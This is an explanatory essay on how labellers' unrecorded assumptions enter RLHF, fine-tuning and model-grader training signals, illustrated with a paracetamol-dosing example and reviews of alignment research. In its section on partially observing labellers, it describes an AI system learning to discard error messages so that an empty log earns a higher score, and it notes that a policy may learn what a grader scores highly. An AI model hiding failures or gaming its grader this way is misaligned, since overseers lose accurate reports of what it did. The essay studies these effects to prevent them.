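# Hidden teacher assumptions in AI training: how they enter the training signal, what models learn from them, and how to find them first

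## Teachers, training signals and the assumptions they carry

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. The signal for this later training comes from teachers, who can be people who write example answers or choose between answers, or other models that do either job. Every teacher takes some things for granted, and those that affect the signal without being recorded in it are hidden assumptions. The trained model can learn them along with what the teacher meant to teach.

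In an invented example, somebody asks a chatbot how much paracetamol is safe. The chatbot produces two replies, and a labeller (a person developers pay or invite to judge model answers) has to pick the better one. One reply says to take one or two 500 mg tablets at a time, with at least four hours between doses and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. The other asks how much the person weighs and whether they have liver trouble. The labeller picks the reply with the dose because they picture a healthy adult with a headache, who would find the questions a nuisance. The developers' file now holds the prompt, the two replies and the choice, but not the labeller's assumption that the person asking was a healthy adult.

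The dose is correct for the patient the labeller imagined. *Paracetamol for adults*, from Britain's NHS, gives the same dose but adds that people under 50 kg may need less, and that the drug may not suit people who have liver or kidney conditions or drink heavily. *Paracetamol dosing for adult patients under 50 kg*, a safety notice from Ireland's HSE, describes a nursing-home resident of 34 kg who received four 1 g doses in 24 hours, twice her maximum. A blood marker of liver damage rose from 26 to 3,200 units per litre, and she spent a week in hospital before recovering. Such harm is rare. Irish staff reported 248 paracetamol incidents with patients under 50 kg between 2021 and 2025, and two of those patients needed treatment. The labeller's assumption about the patient is therefore usually right, which is part of why nobody notices it.

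If developers train a model on thousands of such choices, the rules "give the dose at once" and "give the dose at once to healthy adults" will predict the same labels, so nothing in the data will favour the more careful rule.

Real labels show the same tendency. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) analysed HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between chatbot replies. At equal length, a reply's predicted chance of being chosen was 7 percentage points higher if it gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show what any labeller had in mind. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) speculates that labellers prefer complete but presumptuous answers because they usually judge a single turn and never see what a clarifying question would have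 led to. The paper's experiment gives this some support, since models did 4–5% better at matching users' expected answers when the labels took the next turn into account. But the users were simulated, and the questions were short and factual.

### Three training signals

The simplest signal is a demonstration, an example answer or action for the model to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a model to reproduce demonstrations. In *Lecture 2* of his course on training language models, Lambert explains that developers usually count only the words of the answer, not the prompt, towards the training error. The model therefore learns from everything in the answer, including its tone, its layout and any question it fails to ask. For example, a hospital pharmacist might write a demonstration with a patient's chart open. "Two tablets, up to four times a day" is sound advice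 because the chart shows 70 kg and a healthy liver, but the chart isn't included in the training file. Models can also write the demonstrations, and Lambert describes this as the dominant way to build SFT datasets.

People can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, as Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of the same course, points out. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits this. Its raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the preferred one. Developers train a reward model on many such pairs to give any answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers, then

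P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If the reward model gives the paracetamol dose a score of 2 and the question about weight a score of 1, the formula predicts that a labeller will choose the dose with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. The training error for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. It is 0.31 if the labeller chose the dose and 1.31 if the labeller chose the question, and training adjusts the scores to reduce the total error across pairs. If 90 labellers in 100 choose the dose, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln 9, or about 2.2, whether those 90 people knew something about the asker or only assumed it.

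In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the policy (the model being trained) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also subtract from each score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. Labellers don't need to look at these new answers because the score stands in for their judgement.

Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model, as the teaching notes *Reward modeling* put it, and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. The labels and the assumptions behind them stay the same.

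The judge can also be a model grader, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. Developers can run reinforcement learning against its scores. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) showed outside developers how to do this with OpenAI's own tools, though OpenAI is now withdrawing its graders. In the *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) experiments, a language model read a reference answer to each medical or scientific question and wrote a marking scheme of 7 to 20 items, which then served as the reward. An assumption can therefore enter at several points. If the reference answer is written for a healthy adult, the scheme may well award a mark for stating the adult maximum dose and none for asking about weight.

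*Autorubric* (2026) shows how cheap training against a model grader has become. Its researchers spent about $12 on grading to train a small policy against a Gemini model, which scored answers on criteria curated by experts. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. A different grader also marked new answers from the original and trained models. The result favored the trained model but was inconclusive, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better answers and how much from learning what the Gemini grader scores highly.

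### Where an assumption gets in

With preference pairs it is tempting to look only at the labeller. Movva and colleagues write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three distributions, and the labeller appears in just one of them:

Pr(p, A, B, y) = Pr(p) × Pr(A, B | p) × Pr(y | A, B, p)

Somebody supplies a prompt p, something (usually a language model) generates two candidate answers, A and B, and somebody chooses between them. The label y records the choice.

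The prompt distribution, Pr(p), reflects assumptions about who asks and what they ask about. If everyone who writes prompts is a healthy adult asking on their own behalf, the data will contain no questions from the daughter of a 34 kg patient, and careful labelling cannot add them. The effect of such gaps can look like a value judgement. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, answers that stressed environmental sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 points lower, even though three quarters of the labellers placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues attributed the result to the prompts, because sustainability was irrelevant to most of them. A reward model trained on this data could still penalise answers that stress sustainability when the prompt makes it relevant.

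Whoever chooses how to sample the candidate answers sets the response distribution, Pr(A, B | p), and so decides which preferences labellers can express. If both answers state the dose at once, no labeller can vote for asking a question first. Community Alignment and another dataset, PRISM, gave their labellers the same instruction but sampled answers differently. PRISM drew answers from 21 models, and these differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the topic at all. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with "diverse values", and these differed in content.

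Only the label distribution, Pr(y | A, B, p), contains the labeller's healthy adult.

### Four kinds of hidden assumption

Some hidden assumptions are habits that require no belief about the asker. A labeller who likes lists will tend to pick the answer with bullet points, whatever the bullet points contain. Movva and colleagues measured a preference for structured formatting across their datasets.

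Others are defaults, the choices a teacher makes when the instructions or the question leave something open. The paracetamol labeller, for example, made an assumption about who was asking. Questions also often omit the asker's country, and trained models readily assume one. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) put 60 questions on matters such as unemployment insurance to seven American and Chinese models, in English and in Chinese, without naming a country. When the models were told to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English questions assumed American rules and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese questions assumed China's. All seven models leaned the same way. Without that instruction, the answers to English questions often stayed general or compared countries. One person coded all 2,520 answers, and a second checked 150. The audit establishes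 that deployed models have this default, but it cannot identify the source, which could be the text from their first training as easily as a labeller.

There is more direct evidence for the labelling step. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used questions that don't specify the asker's needs, such as whether coffee is good for you, and gave some evaluators invented details about the asker. The details raised agreement among human evaluators by about 3 to 5 percentage points and, in some comparisons, changed which of two models came out ahead. Presumably, evaluators who weren't given details made differing assumptions about the asker.

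A teacher may also know things that the learner doesn't. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for information that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. In their hypothetical case, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Their feedback is right for their own situations, but the reward model's inputs don't include income. It therefore learns to give lower scores to information about the grant, and the assistant mentions the grant less, even to students who need it.

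The remaining kind of assumption is one the designer makes about the teacher. According to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), the standard method assumes that labellers choose rationally and in line with their long-term aims. Lambert reviews the conditions under which a single score can represent someone's preferences and concludes that essentially none hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing and are sometimes circular. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question the more basic assumption that a label expresses a preference, since people asked about values they have never considered often produce an answer on the spot.

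Labellers can choose the same answer for different reasons, and the label doesn't show which reason applied. A labeller who simply prefers short answers would have made the same choice about paracetamol as the one who assumed the user was a healthy adult. Telling labellers who is asking may correct that assumption, but there is no reason to expect it to change a preference for short answers.

### Neither random error nor a stated rule

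Labellers also make random mistakes, but these are a much smaller problem. Suppose 80% of careful labellers would prefer answer A, and one label in five gets flipped by accident. Then A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the recorded comparisons. The gap between the answers' Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from about 1.4 to 0.75, but A stays ahead, and developers can be surer of that as they collect more labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that if the noise in labellers' valuations is independent and identically distributed across answers (plus a mild technical condition), the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. A shared assumption about who is asking doesn't meet this condition, because it favours one sort of answer every time. More labels from people who share the assumption would only strengthen the evidence for the skewed ranking.

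Labeller inconsistency can be harmless, but the evidence is not reassuring. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent labellers from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Some close votes would flip after any change of panel, but average ratings also moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that working conditions may push labellers' choices in a consistent direction. It presents this as a plausible, testable hypothesis and does not claim to have found the effect in any deployed model. Disagreement is also not always error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes label noise from preference ambiguity, where several answers are valid for different users.

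The assumption would have been a disclosed rule if the developers had written "assume a healthy adult unless the user indicates otherwise" into the labelling instructions. The labels might have been identical, and the model might have behaved just as badly with a 34 kg patient, but a pharmacist could have read the rule and objected to it. Disclosure is a matter of degree, since developers and their suppliers normally keep labelling instructions private. Lambert notes an exception in the instructions that OpenAI released for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, and later took down.

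A model doesn't automatically learn a rule just because people can read it, either. HH-RLHF's builders knew that they had asked for helpfulness in one half of the data and harmlessness in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on both halves without marking which half each example came from. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, it scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a reward model trained on the harmlessness half alone.

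Developers can look for hidden assumptions in roughly the order the work happens. They can start with the assumptions about the teacher built into the learning algorithm, then test the labelling instructions and the people who follow them, read the demonstrations, and examine what the preference data reward. If a model acts as the teacher, it needs its own checks. Developers can then examine how training strengthens a mild habit, and run small trials that may predict side effects before the full run. If a model is already in use, they can work backwards from a habit to the training signal that produced it.

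## What a learning algorithm takes for granted about its teacher

A learning algorithm can infer what a person wants from their choices only if it assumes something about how wants lead to choices. Every method for learning from people therefore contains a model of the person. Designers usually build this model into the training formula before any teacher starts work, and if the model is wrong, it introduces errors into the estimate of what the person wants.

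*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline anyway. A learner that assumes people plan well would have to conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines they then miss, when in fact people underestimate how long work takes. Assuming the wrong bias is no better, because a learner that assumes people overvalue short-term pleasures may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant trained on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

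### Noisy rationality

The usual model of the person is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people tend to choose what is best by their own lights, and that their mistakes are random and become rarer as the difference between the options grows. The probability of a choice rises with the exponential of its value:

P(option) ∝ e^(β × value)

With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the rationality parameter β multiplies the difference between the scores. Suppose a labeller values the reply with the paracetamol dose one point above the reply that asks about weight. If β is 0, they choose at random. They pick the dose 73% of the time if β is 1 and 99% of the time if β is 5. A negative β describes somebody who tends to choose what they value less, so at −1 they pick the dose only 27% of the time.

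We can infer only the product of β and the difference in value from the labels. A labeller who picks the dose 90% of the time could have a β of 1 and a difference of 2.2, or a β of 2.2 and a difference of 1. The standard reward-model formula leaves β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. This does no harm if the true β is the same for every comparison, because multiplying all the scores by one positive number doesn't change their order. But labellers are more careful with some comparisons than others. Suppose a labeller has a β of 2 on medical questions but is tired when judging poems and has a β of 0.5. If the better answer is worth one point more in both cases, the labeller will pick it 88% of the time on medicine and 62% on poetry. The reward model will learn a gap of 2 for medicine and 0.5 for poetry, even though the labeller's preference is equally strong in both.

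Shah and colleagues' simulations show how much a wrong assumption about noise can reduce performance. They placed simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds where a few squares carried rewards or penalties. A learner inferred the rewards from the demonstrators' behaviour, and the researchers measured what share of the maximum reward an agent earned when it planned using the inferred rewards. When the demonstrator was noisy, the agent earned 90.7% if the learner assumed noise but only 8.5% if it assumed perfect rationality. A learner that assumes perfect rationality has to interpret every mistake as something the demonstrator wanted. The opposite error did less harm. When the demonstrator was perfect, the agent earned 87.3% if the learner assumed perfect rationality and 73.9% if it assumed noise.

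Noisy rationality allows for random errors but not systematic ones. A labeller who always pictures a healthy adult will consistently choose the dose, and the formula can account for that consistency only with a large difference in value or a high β, so the mistaken belief looks like a strong preference.

A teacher's systematic error can help a learner that accounts for it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards nearby are worth, so the move doesn't reveal which reward they value. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can infer their preference, but only if it models them as an optimist.

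### Opposite aims, same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner could not work out both a person's aims and their biases by watching them, however long it watched, even if it could already predict everything the person does.

A person can be modelled as a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The reward function gives a value to every action in every situation. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

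For any reward function at all, some planner would produce the behaviour in question. The most troubling alternative reverses both halves of the true pair. Define −p as the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

A chess player who wants to win and plays well makes the same moves as one who wants to lose and is very bad at losing. Watching more games can't tell them apart, because they make the same move in every position. Preference labels have the same ambiguity. A β of 1 with scores of 2 and 1 predicts a 73% chance of choosing the first answer, and so does a β of −1 with scores of −2 and −1.

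When many explanations fit the data, the standard approach in machine learning is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can output the explanation. Reversing a pair adds little more than two minus signs, so the true pair and its opposite are about equally simple. Some useless explanations are probably simpler than either, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or that whatever the person does is by definition what they most want. A realistic account needs a lot of detail about human error, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments, and it is much easier to dispute than the argument from the two minus signs. The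 whole result also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language.

People judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree to some extent. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. A learning algorithm also needs some of these assumptions, and its designers have to supply them because it can't learn them from behaviour alone.

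The paracetamol labeller may care about safety and assume the asker is healthy, or may prefer short answers. Both explanations are more plausible than the idea that the labeller wants to harm the asker and is bad at it, but the learner still needs an assumption to tell the two apart. Telling the labeller that the asker weighs 34 kg would help only if the learner assumes that a labeller who cares about safety will respond sensibly to that information.

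### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Designers have to assume something about the teacher, so it matters how little they can assume. Shah and colleagues replaced the fixed model of the demonstrator with a neural network that learned from examples how each demonstrator planned. They simulated 12 demonstrators. One planned perfectly, five had systematic biases (short-sightedness, overconfidence, underconfidence and two ways of giving too much weight to rewards close at hand), and the other six were noisy versions of the first six.

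The researchers still had to assume that each demonstrator planned the same way across similar worlds. They then tried two further assumptions. In one version, the network was trained on 7,000 demonstrations with their true rewards, then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 more. In the other, the network had no true rewards but started out as an imitation of a perfect planner, which amounts to assuming that demonstrators are nearly rational.

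Across the 12 demonstrators, an agent using the inferred rewards earned on average 67.0% of the maximum reward when the learner assumed perfect rationality and 79.7% when it assumed noisy rationality. When the learner learned the bias instead, the average rose to 89.5% with some known rewards and about 86% with the nearly rational starting point. With neither, it was 2.6%, much as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

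Neural networks are also imprecise planners. For a perfect demonstrator, an exact planning calculation earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the two learned versions earned 86.9% and 86.2%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results are more mixed. The exact calculation also did better on all five biased demonstrators that had no noise, but it earned less than 10% on two of the noisy ones and averaged 71.9% over all 12 demonstrators. So in these worlds, allowing for random mistakes mattered more than identifying a particular bias.

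It is unclear how much of this applies to people labelling chatbot answers. The demonstrators were simulated, the worlds were 14 squares wide, and real people may have different biases in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend that designers build in what psychologists already know about human bias and have the algorithm learn the rest from data.

### Many labellers, one score

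A reward model usually learns from many labellers at once, and the standard formula treats them as a single noisy person. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when labellers differ in some way the reward model can't see, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others in the pool. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of all pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

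Suppose the pool contains three replies to the paracetamol question. Reply A gives the dose, B gives the dose and asks about weight, and C only asks about weight. Sixty per cent of labellers picture a healthy adult and rank the replies A, B, C. The other 40% picture somebody frail and rank them B, C, A. If the developers compare only A and B, A wins by 60 to 40. If they add C and sample all the pairs equally, the win rates are:

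| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (dose) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B (dose and question) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C (question only) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B now comes first because of C, although no labeller changed their mind and C was no labeller's favourite. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these win rates puts B's score about 0.3 above A's. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of labellers would choose B over A, but only 40% do.

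B may well be the better reply, since no labeller ranks it last. But A beats each of the others head to head, and many people would expect such an option to win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failing to choose it as a known weakness of Borda count. The developers never decided between these ways of settling a disagreement. The result depended on their training formula and on which replies they compared. If they had never paired B with C, A would have stayed on top. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also points out, citing Dai and Fleisig, that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of answers and changes while developers are still collecting data.

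Borda count also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour A falsely ranked C above B, B's total would fall to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, leaving A first with 1.2.

A comparison also doesn't record how much the choice matters. Suppose that asking about weight lowers value by one point for each labeller in the 60% group. If the others each gain half a point, the question lowers average value by 0.4, and if they each gain 10 points, it raises average value by 3.4, but the labels are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data. They don't claim that average value is always the right target, since it can depend heavily on a few people with extreme preferences.

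Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the range is a bell curve whose mean and spread both come from the same preference pairs. A wide spread suggests that the answer's value depends on something missing from the data. The researchers also calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain.

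They tested this on HH-RLHF. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half of the data and 0.77 for the harmlessness half, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method had detected the mixture. They then ranked each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, so that an answer that was helpful by one standard and harmful by the other would rank low. With a second version of the method, which uses a set of fixed score levels instead of a bell curve, the reward model preferred the harmful answer to 13.4% of the trick prompts, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without the cautious ranking, the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary model did.

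These results are for reward models, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with them. The method also shows only that labels conflict over an answer. It doesn't identify what is missing, so a person has to read examples and work out why the labels conflict. Ranking by the worst plausible score makes sense for dangerous requests, but it would also penalise any answer that a minority strongly disliked. The most serious limit is that the method relies on disagreement. It would probably flag the paracetamol replies if 40% of labellers pictured somebody frail, but if every labeller pictured a healthy adult, the labels would agree and the assumption would go unnoticed.

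### Labellers who see only part of what happened

A labeller may also know less than the system they are judging. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an AI system installs software and a person judges its work from the log. The system can add an instruction that discards error messages, so an empty log may mean that everything worked or that something failed without leaving a message. The paper represents the person's interpretation of an empty log as the probability they assign to a hidden error.

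Suppose the installation works 60% of the time, and the person awards 1 point for a success and 0 for a failure. If errors appear in the log, the system earns 0.6 points on average. If the system discards them, the log is always empty, and a person who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden error will award 0.9 every time. Training on these scores would teach the system to discard error messages, even though the software works no more often. The training would also favour a method that works 30% of the time and hides its errors over one that works 85% of the time and shows them. At a 60% success rate, hiding errors raises the average score unless the person puts the chance that an empty log conceals a failure at 40%, the true failure rate, or higher.

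The labeller in this example scores sensibly, given what they believe. The mistake is in the learning algorithm, which treats the score as a judgement of what happened rather than of what the labeller thinks happened. A designer who knew how suspicious the labeller was could correct for this, but would need an accurate model of the labeller's beliefs as well as their preferences. *When Your AIs Deceive You* simplifies its example by making the labeller equally suspicious of an empty log and of one that goes quiet after a successful first step, though it notes that real people may treat these differently.

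### Changing the teacher to fit the model

If the standard model of the teacher is poor, designers can choose a different one. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) try to recover the reasons a preference label leaves out by asking people which features mattered. They treat any unmentioned feature as irrelevant to that choice. The algorithm then creates extra training pairs by swapping the irrelevant features between the two options and keeping the label. In tests on choosing mushrooms and booking flights, this produced accurate reward models from fewer comparisons, and a user study found no significant increase in effort.

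The approach has a weakness with hidden assumptions. Suppose the paracetamol labeller explains that they chose a reply because it was direct, and the other reply included a warning about liver disease. The algorithm would move the warning to the chosen reply and keep the label, as if the warning made no difference, even though the labeller may never have considered liver disease.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues keep the algorithm's preference model and try to make people behave more like it. Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle crossing a grid. Each move lost points, hitting a sheep lost 50, coins earned points, and reaching the destination earned 50. The researchers taught all participants these values beforehand.

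Algorithms more commonly assume that people judging such clips prefer the one in which the vehicle collects more points, whatever its prospects afterwards. An algorithm can instead assume that people prefer the clip with less regret, which measures how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best available. The two assumptions can give different answers because a poor decision can have a good result, as when someone buys a lottery ticket that happens to win.

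The researchers tried three interventions. They displayed each clip's points or regret on the screen, trained people to calculate one or the other and choose accordingly, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage people to judge by points, and which path reflected better decision-making to encourage them to judge by regret. They also trained some people in the delivery game and then collected their choices in a different game set in space. The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule.

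| Intervention | Target rule | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | Points | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Figures on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Points | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Points | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Different question | Points | 54.8% | 65.2% |
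| Different question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The on-screen figures had a large effect, but developers can show them only if they already know the true values, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this only as a proof of concept. Training people also worked well, except when they learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a new game. The researchers suspect fatigue, and those participants reported more difficulty focusing. Changing the question had a significant effect only for points. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage a third rule significantly shifted people towards regret instead.

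The training and question experiments had only nine or ten people in each group. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the main training experiment and 33 of 60 from the main question experiment for poor understanding or inattention. Better conformity usually produced a better reward function. But the algorithm learned a poor one from people who had learned to judge by points, even though they followed that rule closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness in the points rule.

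They say they aim to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. Their survey casts some doubt on whether the labels still express those preferences. People trained to judge by points rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, close to the midpoint of a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), yet their choices matched it about three quarters of the time. Those labels are stronger evidence that people had learned a rule than of which path they thought was better. The regret group rated its rule 6.3, and untrained people already followed that rule fairly closely, so the training may have helped people here apply a standard they accepted.

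The neutral question isn't a pure measure of preference either, because it leaves people to decide whether to judge the result or the decision. In the game, the researchers could at least compare each choice with values they had set, but developers have no such values for most chatbot answers. Most developers compare single replies, for which the points and regret rules largely coincide, so the choice of rule matters less for them, but the broader risk remains. If developers trained the paracetamol labellers to judge each reply by its immediate usefulness, they would probably get more consistent labels and a reward model that predicts them better. But the labellers who had pictured a healthy adult would still do so, and the 40% who had pictured somebody frail would have less reason to choose the reply that asks a question.

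## Writing labelling instructions and testing the labellers

Suppose 20 labellers compare the two replies about paracetamol. Twelve choose the reply that gives the dose, and eight choose the one that asks about weight. Developers can't tell which labellers are wrong, or whether any are, until they have decided what the labellers' role is. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles and points out that developers rarely say which one they have chosen.

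### What the labellers are for

In the role that Coyne calls extension, labellers stand in for developers who don't have time to judge every pair, so the correct label is the one the developers would have given. If the developers would have chosen the question about weight, the 12 labellers have misunderstood the job, and the developers can retrain or overrule them. OpenAI's researchers mostly treated labelling for InstructGPT this way. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing labellers.

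Labellers can also provide evidence about something the developers don't know. Whether eight tablets a day is safe for a 34 kg patient doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so developers should choose labellers for their knowledge and combine their votes. If five pharmacists are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 84% of the time. That gain disappears if all five assume the patient is a healthy adult, because they will then tend to make the same mistake. The evidence may instead be about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a joke offensive. In that case a 60–40 split is the finding, and developers should record it rather than reduce it to a majority verdict.

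Finally, labellers may have authority, meaning developers treat them as representatives of the public who are entitled to decide. Coyne compares such a panel to a "mini-legislature". The eight who chose the question aren't mistaken, so the developers should preserve the disagreement and settle it by a fair procedure. Majority rule is the usual starting point, though Coyne leaves the choice of procedure open. The panel has this authority only if it is a random or representative sample and the developers have agreed to respect its decisions, which they seldom do explicitly.

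| Role | What the 12–8 split means | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Some labellers misread the developers' wishes | Retrain or overrule them |
| Evidence about a fact | Some labellers are mistaken | Combine the votes of people with relevant knowledge |
| Evidence about a community | Opinion is divided 60–40 | Average the votes and keep the share |
| Authority | People with equal standing disagree | Preserve the split and settle it by a fair procedure |

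These roles can undermine each other. A panel recruited to represent the public no longer does so if developers drop the members who disagree with them. Coyne also warns that a company could present its labels as other people's judgement while keeping control of the result, which would make it look less responsible for harmful answers than it is.

Coyne recommends splitting the labelling into separate questions and choosing a role for each. He treats medication doses as a matter of fact because developers know no more about them than labellers do. But untrained labellers know no more than developers either, so his reasoning supports hiring pharmacists. The paracetamol pair also raises the question of whether 100 people should have to give their weight to protect two of them, which pharmacists can't settle. Developers could decide that themselves or leave it to a representative panel. They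 would then have to combine the separate judgements into one reward, and Coyne accepts that this means choosing again who decides how much each judgement counts.

### Vague words and copied examples

Published guidelines often leave the labeller's role unclear. The InstructGPT instructions asked labellers to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne notes that a labeller reading this wouldn't know whether to apply the company's standard, the community's or their own. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic deliberately let its "crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". The researchers wanted to test training methods rather than define helpfulness, and they hoped that varied data would be as useful as a smaller, more closely checked set.

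Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A labeller who takes it to mean actionable would choose the paracetamol dose every time, so their labels wouldn't look careless. This may partly explain why direct advice did better than clarifying questions in HH-RLHF, but the labels alone can't confirm it.

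Developers can make their wishes clearer with worked examples, but people tend to copy examples too closely. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets of questions for testing language models. Paid workers wrote the questions after reading instructions that usually contained several examples. On average, 73% of a dataset's examples shared one pattern of wording, and about 60% of the workers' questions had the same pattern. In one dataset about the duration of events, all three examples used the words "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions.

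"How long" is also a natural way to ask about duration, so Parmar and colleagues tested whether the examples made people use it more. They asked graduate students to write questions with and without examples in the instructions. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. In a second task, "what is the name" appeared in 32% with examples and 8% without. The test had only ten participants, but the differences are large.

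The copying also affected what models learned. When the researchers trained a small model only on questions that matched the pattern, it scored 55.9 on average on matching test questions and 42.2 on the rest. With the full training data, the scores were 56.4 and 52.4. Larger models had smaller gaps. Today's models are far larger than any in the study, so their gaps may be smaller still, though a better model doesn't stop labellers from copying examples.

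The study doesn't apply directly to labellers who choose between replies, because they don't write anything, but they could still copy the verdicts they are shown. If the direct answer wins in every worked example, they may conclude that direct answers should win. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different sample from a large and varied pool. Adding more examples of the same sort may not help, since the datasets whose workers exaggerated the pattern had relatively many examples. For the paracetamol question, developers could show the same two replies twice, once with a healthy 75 kg asker and once with a 34 kg asker, with opposite verdicts.

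### What to tell labellers about the question

Malaviya and colleagues took 3,580 questions from five collections that researchers use to test chatbots. Three language models agreed that 1,881 of them needed more context. No labelling instructions could cover all the missing details, which included the asker's expertise, age, location and profession, the purpose of the question, and the kind of answer the person wanted.

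*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "basic" value judgements, which hold in all circumstances, and non-basic ones, which new information could reverse. Developers can apply this distinction to a sample of real prompts, each with two replies, by asking what fact about the asker would reverse the choice between the replies. The facts that come up repeatedly belong in the instructions.

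The question of who is asking will probably come up most often. "Assume a typical user" is a poor instruction because each labeller will picture a different person. "Assume an adult whose weight and health you don't know" is better because it stops the labeller from assuming the user is healthy and prompts them to check whether the reply would be safe for someone else.

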